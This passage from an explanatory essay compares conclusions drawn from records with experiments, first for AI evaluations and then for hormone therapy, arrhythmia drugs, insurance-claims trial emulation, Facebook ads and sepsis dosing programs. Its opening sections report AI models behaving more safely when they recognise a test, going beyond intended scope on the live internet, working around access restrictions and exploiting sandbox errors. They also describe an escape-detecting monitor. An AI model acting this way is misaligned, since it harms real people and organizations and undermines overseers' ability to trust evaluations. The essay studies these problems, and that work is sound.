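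Other tests may have the opposite bias. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an organization that tests AI models for deception, reported in the talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (2025) that removing a model's awareness of being tested increased covert harmful behaviour, while adding it had the reverse effect. A test that the model recognises as a test would therefore make it look safer than it is, whereas the evaluations at OpenAI made agents look worse. Developers can't apply the same correction to all evaluation results.

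Calculating a correction for a particular model requires knowing how its beliefs about being tested affect its actions, and how often it holds those beliefs in real use. In the forum post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) argues that Anthropic's safety report for Claude Mythos 5.2 contains too little about how these beliefs affect the model's actions. In 43% of its automated audits of the model, Anthropic found signs that awareness of a test had shaped a substantive choice, up from 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. According to the post, Anthropic gave little or no estimate of whether this made the model's behaviour look better or worse.

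Developers can also make the stand-in more realistic. OpenAI's *Predicting LLM safety before release by simulating deployment* describes a method that takes recent conversations with real users, removes identifying details, and has a new model respond in place of the old one. Real conversations give the model fewer signs that it is being tested. But like any fixed record, they don't show how a user or a website would have reacted to an action that the old model never took.

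Checking such a stand-in requires data from real use. OpenAI had five of its models write new replies in roughly 100,000 older public conversations, then compared the rates of 19 kinds of undesirable behaviour with its best estimates for real use. It was concerned that people now use AI differently, so the older conversations might not reveal the same failures. Reweighting the conversations could correct for changes in how common each kind of request is, but not for requests of a kind missing from the older conversations.

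### Evaluations without the live internet

Until recently, some evaluations of AI agents weren't fully isolated. In a cybersecurity exercise at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, Claude Mythos 5 had to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. The institute had deliberately left internet access on, which was its standard practice then but no longer is. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the intended scope in 9 of 43 runs and affected real people and organizations.

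Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) described similar cases, in which Claude had submitted a sensitive form on a real website or worked around restrictions on access to data. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic judged that the cases identified so far had minimal real-world impact. Southern's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (2026) reported that Anthropic also cut off live web access for its internal evaluations.

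Isolation lets developers run experiments that would be unacceptable on the live internet. Suppose they want to know whether a change in training halves the rate of unsanctioned actions from the 21% in the institute's runs. They would need about 190 runs of each version for a reasonably reliable answer, and about 60 of the 380 runs would include an unsanctioned action. In a sandbox, they can allow these actions, repeat each run with one detail changed, and learn which details affect the model's behaviour.

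One such detail is whether the model believes its actions are real. Anthropic investigated this after incidents in which models had been told they were in a simulation but were in fact online. It edited a transcript to make it clearer that the situation was real, and Claude Mythos 5 still took offensive actions, although it acknowledged a greater chance of real harm. This suggests that mistakenly believing it was in a simulation wasn't the whole explanation, but the evidence comes from variations on one transcript.

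A sandbox also has to be sealed. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier that watches for attempts to escape a test environment and for unexpected internet access. If it detects either, it blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic also reviewed recent evaluations and found that models had used configuration errors in several sandboxes, though this had not compromised any outside systems.

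Without internet access, developers can't observe outcomes that depend on real websites and the people who run them. If a model tries to reach a real site from an isolated environment, they can see the attempt but not what the model would have done after getting in, or how long the site's owners would have taken to notice. An unconvincing copy of the internet may also lead the model to suspect a test. Developers can make the copy more convincing by replaying recordings of real websites offline, but a recording can't show how a website would respond to a form that nobody has submitted before.

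## Field records from medicine and advertising

Hospital records have the same gap as recorded websites, because they can't show how patients would have done on a treatment the patients never received. In medicine and advertising, though, researchers have often run the missing experiment later, and its results can be used to check what people had concluded from the records.

### Hormones that seemed to protect the heart

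Hormone therapy relieves menopausal symptoms such as hot flushes and prevents bone loss. US prescriptions rose from 13.6 million in 1982 to 31.7 million in 1992, according to *Randomized Trials Built on Sand*, partly because people expected further benefits. In observational studies, where women and their doctors chose whether to use hormones, the women who took them had much less coronary heart disease.

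The Women's Health Initiative (WHI) tested this with randomized trials. It assigned 16,608 women aged 50 to 79 to estrogen plus progestin or a placebo, and 10,739 women who had had a hysterectomy to estrogen alone or a placebo. The table compares its results with those of a 1998 analysis that pooled the observational studies. A figure below 1 means less heart disease among women on hormones, and the brackets contain the 95% confidence interval.

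| Treatment | Observational studies | WHI trials |
|---|---|---|
| Estrogen plus progestin | 0.66 (0.53–0.84) | 1.29 (1.02–1.63) |
| Estrogen alone | 0.70 (0.65–0.75) | 0.94 (0.78–1.14) |

The 0.94 figure comes from *A Reappraisal of Women's Health Initiative Estrogen-Alone Trial*. Both trials ended early. According to *Impact of Cyclooxygenase Inhibitors in the Women's Health Initiative Hormone Trials*, the first ended because of breast cancer risk, and the second because of more strokes and no protection for the heart.

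The most likely error is confounding. If the combined treatment really multiplies risk by 1.29, the observational studies could have found 0.66 only if the women who took it had about half the underlying risk of those who didn't. *Effect of Hormone Replacement Therapy on Cardiovascular Outcomes*, which pooled ten trials with 38,908 participants and found no effect on coronary events, suggests diet and lifestyle as possible reasons for such a difference. The interval for estrogen alone, from 0.65 to 0.75, is narrow, but it accounts only for chance and not for confounding.

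The studies and the trials may also have both been right, but about different women. The WHI's participants were 63 on average, and most had passed menopause more than ten years earlier, according to *Cardiovascular Risk Associated with Menopause and Menopause Hormone Therapy*. The "timing hypothesis" is that hormones carry a different risk for women who start them near menopause. *Menopausal Hormone Therapy and Cardiovascular Risk* traces this hypothesis to later subgroup analyses. If it is right, part of the gap comes from applying results from one population to another. Subgroup analyses are weaker evidence than the main comparison, so it's still unclear how much of the gap this explains.

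### Drugs that worked on the wrong variable

After a heart attack, many people have ventricular extra beats, in which a main chamber of the heart contracts before it has filled. People with more of these beats are more likely to die. *Prognostic significance of ventricular ectopic activity in survivors of acute myocardial infarction* followed 1,640 patients on placebo, of whom 163 died in about two years. The beats predicted death even after adjustment for 16 other factors. It was also plausible that the beats caused deaths, because they can turn into a fatal rhythm. Doctors therefore prescribed drugs to suppress them.

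An early warning came from *Relationship between clinical features of acute myocardial infarction and ventricular runs* (1981), which concluded that the patients most likely to have bursts of extra heartbeats died more often because of severe heart disease, not because of the bursts.

The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) first gave patients one of three drugs to see whether it suppressed their extra beats. It did so in 1,727 of 2,309 patients, and the researchers then randomly assigned those 1,727 to an active drug or a placebo. The trial's *Preliminary report* (1989) gives these results for two of the drugs, encainide and flecainide, after an average of ten months:

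| Outcome | Drug (730 patients) | Placebo (725 patients) |
|---|---|---|
| Death from arrhythmia, or cardiac arrest survived | 33 (4.5%) | 9 (1.2%) |
| Death from any cause | 56 (7.7%) | 22 (3.0%) |

The researchers stopped this part of the trial. Journal Watch (1991) reported a final count of 63 deaths among 755 patients on the drugs and 26 among 743 on placebo.

This error differed from the one about hormones. Doctors knew that the drugs suppressed extra heartbeats, which were correlated with death, but wrongly assumed that suppressing them would prevent deaths. Adjusting for 16 factors had not revealed the mistake.

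But CAST doesn't prove that extra beats are harmless. It could reveal their effect only if the drugs affected patients solely by suppressing them, just as randomizing diet reveals the effect of cholesterol only if diet affects the heart through cholesterol alone. The drugs may have done some good by suppressing the beats and more harm in another way. A doctor deciding whether to prescribe them needed to know only their total effect.

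Doctors would have had trouble noticing the harm without a trial. With 40 such patients on the drugs, a doctor would expect about three deaths in ten months instead of one, and could easily attribute the difference to bad luck. Confounding could also have made the drugs look good. In CAST and its continuation, patients whose extra beats were easy to suppress had about 40% fewer arrhythmic deaths and cardiac arrests than patients whose extra beats were hard to suppress, so a doctor who saw patients do well after their extra beats disappeared might have credited the drug.

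Banning the trial would have removed the comparison group that made the danger visible, without protecting patients who were already getting these drugs from their doctors. By contrast, banning a robot from testing an action that nobody has taken before does prevent the harm.

The trial may also have made doctors too cautious. *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* (2026) accepts the warning against flecainide for patients like those in CAST, but argues that doctors extended it to other heart conditions without direct evidence. If the drug helps some patients with those other conditions, doctors who avoid it are missing an effective treatment.

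### Thirty-two trials reconstructed from insurance records

Reversals like these are well known because they were surprising, so they are a poor guide to how often records mislead. Wang and Schneeweiss (2023), in *Emulation of Randomized Clinical Trials With Nonrandomized Database Analyses*, approached the question systematically in a project called RCT-DUPLICATE. They tried to reproduce 32 drug trials using US insurance claims:

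1. They chose trials for which the claims recorded the treatments, the outcome and the main confounders.
2. They found insured patients who met each trial's entry rules and had just started one of the drugs under comparison.
3. They matched patients who were about equally likely to get either drug, judging by more than 100 characteristics.
4. They registered a full plan publicly before comparing outcomes between the groups.

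Across the trials, the correlation between the two sets of results was 0.82, where 1 would be a perfect straight-line relationship. In 24 of the 32 pairs, the results differed by no more than chance could explain. The correlation was 0.93 for the 16 trials whose design the researchers could follow closely and 0.53 for the other 16. These figures are less exact than they look, because the researchers devised this division after the main study and because removing one or two unusual trials could move the overall correlation anywhere from 0.44 to 0.86.

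Four of the trials show what adjustment can and can't do. The numbers are hazard ratios, which compare how fast bad outcomes occur in two groups, and a figure below 1 favours the drug being tested:

| Trial | Condition | Trial result | Records, unadjusted | Records, adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HORIZON-PFT | Osteoporosis | 0.59 | 1.08 | 0.72 |
| LEADER | Diabetes | 0.87 | 0.57 | 0.82 |
| SAVOR-TIMI | Diabetes | 1.00 | 0.65 | 0.81 |
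| IMPACT | Chronic lung disease | 0.85 | 1.22 | 1.13 |

Adjustment worked well for the osteoporosis and diabetes drugs. The unadjusted records made the osteoporosis drug look useless and greatly exaggerated the benefit of the diabetes drug. Matching moved both estimates most of the way to the trial results.

In SAVOR-TIMI, it removed only about half of the error. The trial used a placebo, which nobody takes in ordinary care, so the researchers used patients on a much cheaper, established class of drugs as the comparison group. They expected those patients to differ in income and social circumstances, which insurance claims record poorly. Such differences confound the comparison because the data have no column for them, as with the factory's valve.

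The disagreement over IMPACT may also have arisen because its participants had to stop their usual treatment when the trial began, which can temporarily make lung disease worse. Patients in the insurance records didn't stop in this way, so the two studies measured slightly different effects.

Heyard, Held and colleagues found in *Design Differences Explain Variation in Results* (2023) that such mismatches could account for most of the disagreement in RCT-DUPLICATE. Their measure of disagreement, which equals 1 when chance explains all of it, fell from 1.90 to 1.00 after they allowed for three features of the trials: starting treatment in hospital, stopping an earlier treatment, and testing a drug that takes a long time to work. But they selected these three features by comparing 1,024 models on only 29 pairs, so the fit is probably too good.

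Two thirds of the trials compared one active drug with another, which also reduces confounding. All the patients in these comparisons have the same illness and have started treatment for it, and a doctor's choice between two similar drugs may have little to do with which patients are likely to die.

### Less agreement elsewhere

Other comparisons of records with trials have produced lower figures. Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Concordance between target trial emulation and randomised controlled trials*, collected 106 attempts to reproduce specific trials. The correlation between the effects estimated from records and those found in the trials was 0.58 overall and 0.83 in the 62 closest attempts. The estimates from records were close to the trial results on average, but there were large errors in both directions.

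Cancer registries did much worse. *Evaluation of the Use of Cancer Registry Data for Comparative Effectiveness Research* (Kumar, Guss and colleagues, 2020) compared 141 trials with a national US registry. The correlation between the registry and trial results was 0.17 before adjustment and 0.26 after. The registry doesn't contain laboratory results or a measure of how well patients manage everyday activities. Doctors are likely to consider both when they decide who can tolerate an operation or chemotherapy, and both can affect survival.

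In 92 of these trials, the treatments didn't differ significantly, but the adjusted registry data showed a significant difference for 57 of them. Some of those differences could be real rather than errors in the records, though sample size can't explain every mismatch. The median trial had 396 patients and the median registry analysis had 6,543, so the registry analyses could detect effects that the trials were too small to find.

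### Five thousand facts about each user

Withholding an ad from a control group harms nobody, but the ad then reaches fewer people, so advertisers often run campaigns without one. Gordon, Moakler and Zettelmeyer (2022), in *Close Enough?*, used 663 experiments at Facebook to test whether the company's records could make up for a missing control group. Each experiment had randomly divided users into a test group, who could be shown the ad, and a control group, who couldn't. About 77% of the test group saw it.

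The researchers then ignored the control group and compared users in the test group who had seen the ad with users who hadn't. They adjusted for more than 5,000 features, including users' interests, their earlier dealings with the advertiser and Facebook's own predictions of how they would respond. The table gives the median lift, which is the percentage by which an ad increases an outcome among the people who see it:

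| Outcome | Experiment | Records, double machine learning | Records, matching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early steps, such as viewing a page | 29% | 83% | 173% |
| Middle steps, such as filling a basket | 18% | 58% | 176% |
| Late steps, such as buying | 5% | 24% | 64% |

Double machine learning predicts who will see an ad and who will buy, then uses both predictions to correct the comparison. It was the better method, but it still greatly overstated the typical effect. With a lift of 5%, the ad caused about 5 of every 105 purchases by people who saw it. An advertiser who estimated the lift at 24% would credit the ad with about 20 of them.

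Gordon and colleagues attribute the errors more to the data than to the statistical methods. Facebook auctions each ad space, and the winner depends partly on how likely the user is to respond at that moment. The platform doesn't usually keep the details of each auction, so an analyst can't fully reconstruct why one user saw the ad and a similar user didn't. The adjusted estimates improved on a raw comparison in roughly four cases out of five, but a large bias remained. Errors were greater for campaigns aimed at people who had already dealt with the advertiser, many of whom might have bought anyway.

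In RCT-DUPLICATE, 75% of the results from records were statistically compatible with the trial. By a similar standard, only 25% of the double machine learning estimates in the Facebook study were compatible with the experiments (415 of 1,673, since most experiments measured several outcomes). The comparison makes the Facebook estimates look a little worse than they were, because experiments with millions of users can reveal even small errors. But the errors for purchases were large, with a median of 57 percentage points.

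More data about each person therefore didn't produce more accurate answers. The insurance study had far fewer features but an easier problem. It compared treatments for the same illness, in cases the researchers had picked because the important confounders were recorded. Facebook's system selects people by predicting the outcome the advertiser wants to influence. The effects of ads are also small, so a bias that would barely change the conclusion about a drug that halves deaths can be larger than the effect of an ad on purchases.

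### Which inferences reach a trial

These percentages don't measure how often conclusions from records are wrong in general, because every case was selected in some way. People run a trial when they doubt a treatment enough to test it and consider it safe enough to assign at random. Wang and Schneeweiss then chose the trials that looked easiest to reproduce. Gordon and colleagues could study only advertisers who had chosen to experiment.

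Researchers also nearly always knew a trial's result before they tried to reproduce it. Even with an honest plan, that knowledge can influence which analyses they design and publish. Wang and colleagues contrast their findings with an earlier review by Hemkens and colleagues of only those observational studies published before the corresponding trials. In 16 comparisons, those studies markedly overstated the benefits of treatment.

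RCT-DUPLICATE included two trials that were still running when the researchers analysed the records. From the records, they estimated hazard ratios of 0.91 and 1.35, and the trial results were later 0.98 and 1.28. Both predictions were good, but there were only two, and the second trial's result was too imprecise to be a demanding test.

The evidence is weakest for experiments that safety rules forbid, because there are no trial results to compare with the field records. Agreement between the two in permitted cases may be a poor guide to the forbidden ones. When a treatment is dangerous, doctors are likely to choose carefully who gets it, and that selection produces confounding.

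### Learning to treat sepsis without trying treatments

Sepsis is organ failure caused by the body's response to an infection. More than 40% of patients with septic shock, its most severe form, die in hospital, according to *Artificial intelligence in health care*. Doctors give fluids and vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure, but still debate the right balance between them, and a computer program can't settle the question by trying out doses on critically ill patients.

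In 2018, Matthieu Komorowski and colleagues published the AI Clinician, a program that used offline reinforcement learning to learn doses from patient records. *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* describes how it works. The researchers divided the records of 17,083 intensive care patients into four-hour blocks. For each block, the program assigns the patient to one of 750 groups with similar measurements, then suggests doses of fluid and vasopressor.

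When the researchers checked the system on other records, patients whose doctors had given doses close to its suggestions were less likely to die. *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Applied at the Point of Care* takes this as evidence that such systems exceed "by many-fold the lifetime experience of human clinicians" in improving outcomes. That inference is much too strong because nobody had assigned the doses at random.

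Critics of this approach point out that sicker patients receive more treatment. Suppose a program recommends a low dose for everyone, but the size of the dose doesn't affect survival. Half of the patients are mildly ill, and 10% of them die. The other half are severely ill, and 40% of them die. Doctors give the low dose to 80% of the mild cases and 20% of the severe ones. Then 16% of the patients whose treatment matched the advice die, compared with 34% of the others. The advice appears to halve deaths, although following it would save no one.

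Adjusting for severity would remove the confounding in this example, and the 750 groups are an attempt to do that. But two patients in the same group may look very different to a doctor at the bedside, and one may be deteriorating quickly within a four-hour block. If the doctor responds to something that isn't in the program's data, the confounding remains.

The direction of the resulting error is hard to predict. *A Reinforcement Learning Model for Optimal Treatment Strategies in Intensive Care* reports that doctors gave neither fluids nor vasopressors about 25% of the time, and that all of its learned policies withheld treatment less often. One might expect the opposite, since high doses go to patients who are likely to die, which can make treatment look harmful. The policies may reflect a real benefit that doctors were missing, or other biases may have outweighed this one. The records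 alone don't show which explanation is correct.

### Newer sepsis studies

More recent systems have the same difficulty. In 2025, Kalimouttou and colleagues published a study called OVISS, in which a program learned when to start vasopressin, one of the vasopressors, from more than 14,000 patients. *ABC’S of AI* (2026), a guide for doctors, reports that following the program would supposedly have multiplied the odds of death by 0.81. It also introduces the E-value, which measures how strong a hidden confounder would have to be to explain such a result away. For an outcome as common as death in septic shock, the usual approximation first converts the odds ratio to a risk ratio, R = √(1/0.81) ≈ 1.11. Then

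E = R + √(R × (R − 1)) ≈ 1.46

A hidden factor could account for the whole apparent benefit if it were associated with both the treatment and death by a factor of 1.46, beyond what the study adjusted for. That is a weak association for intensive care, where a patient's condition strongly influences both treatment and survival.

Researchers often check a learned policy on records from other hospitals. Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026) did this for a steroid-dosing policy learned with a pessimistic offline method, in *Optimization of glucocorticoid administration in patients with sepsis using reinforcement learning*. The check can reveal chance correlations, which are unlikely to reappear in new data. It is much less useful against confounding, because doctors at other hospitals also give more treatment to sicker patients.

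Zhang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Severity-stratified vasopressor-escalation strategies in septic shock*, note that randomized trials have found no clearly best drug to add to norepinephrine, the usual first vasopressor, while in patient records the best choice appears to depend on severity. The trials may have averaged over patients who need different drugs. But doctors also consider severity when choosing a drug, so confounding could produce the pattern in the records.

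Prospective studies have begun to test parts of the problem. *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* used 24 patient scenarios to test how the AI Clinician's advice affects what doctors prescribe. Because the experiment measured doctors' decisions, it provides no evidence about whether patients would live longer.

*Protocol and Statistical Analysis Plan for the Vasopressin for Septic Shock* describes the VASSPR trial, which measures deaths within 28 days. The trial randomly assigns hospitals to periods in which their guidelines recommend starting vasopressin at a norepinephrine dose of either 0.1 or 0.4 micrograms per kilogram per minute. Doctors still decide on treatment under both guidelines, so the trial can vary the timing without letting a program experiment freely on patients. It can show whether starting vasopressin earlier saves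 lives on average, but not whether a program can pick the right moment for each patient. Testing that would require randomly assigning some patients or hospitals to receive the program's advice.
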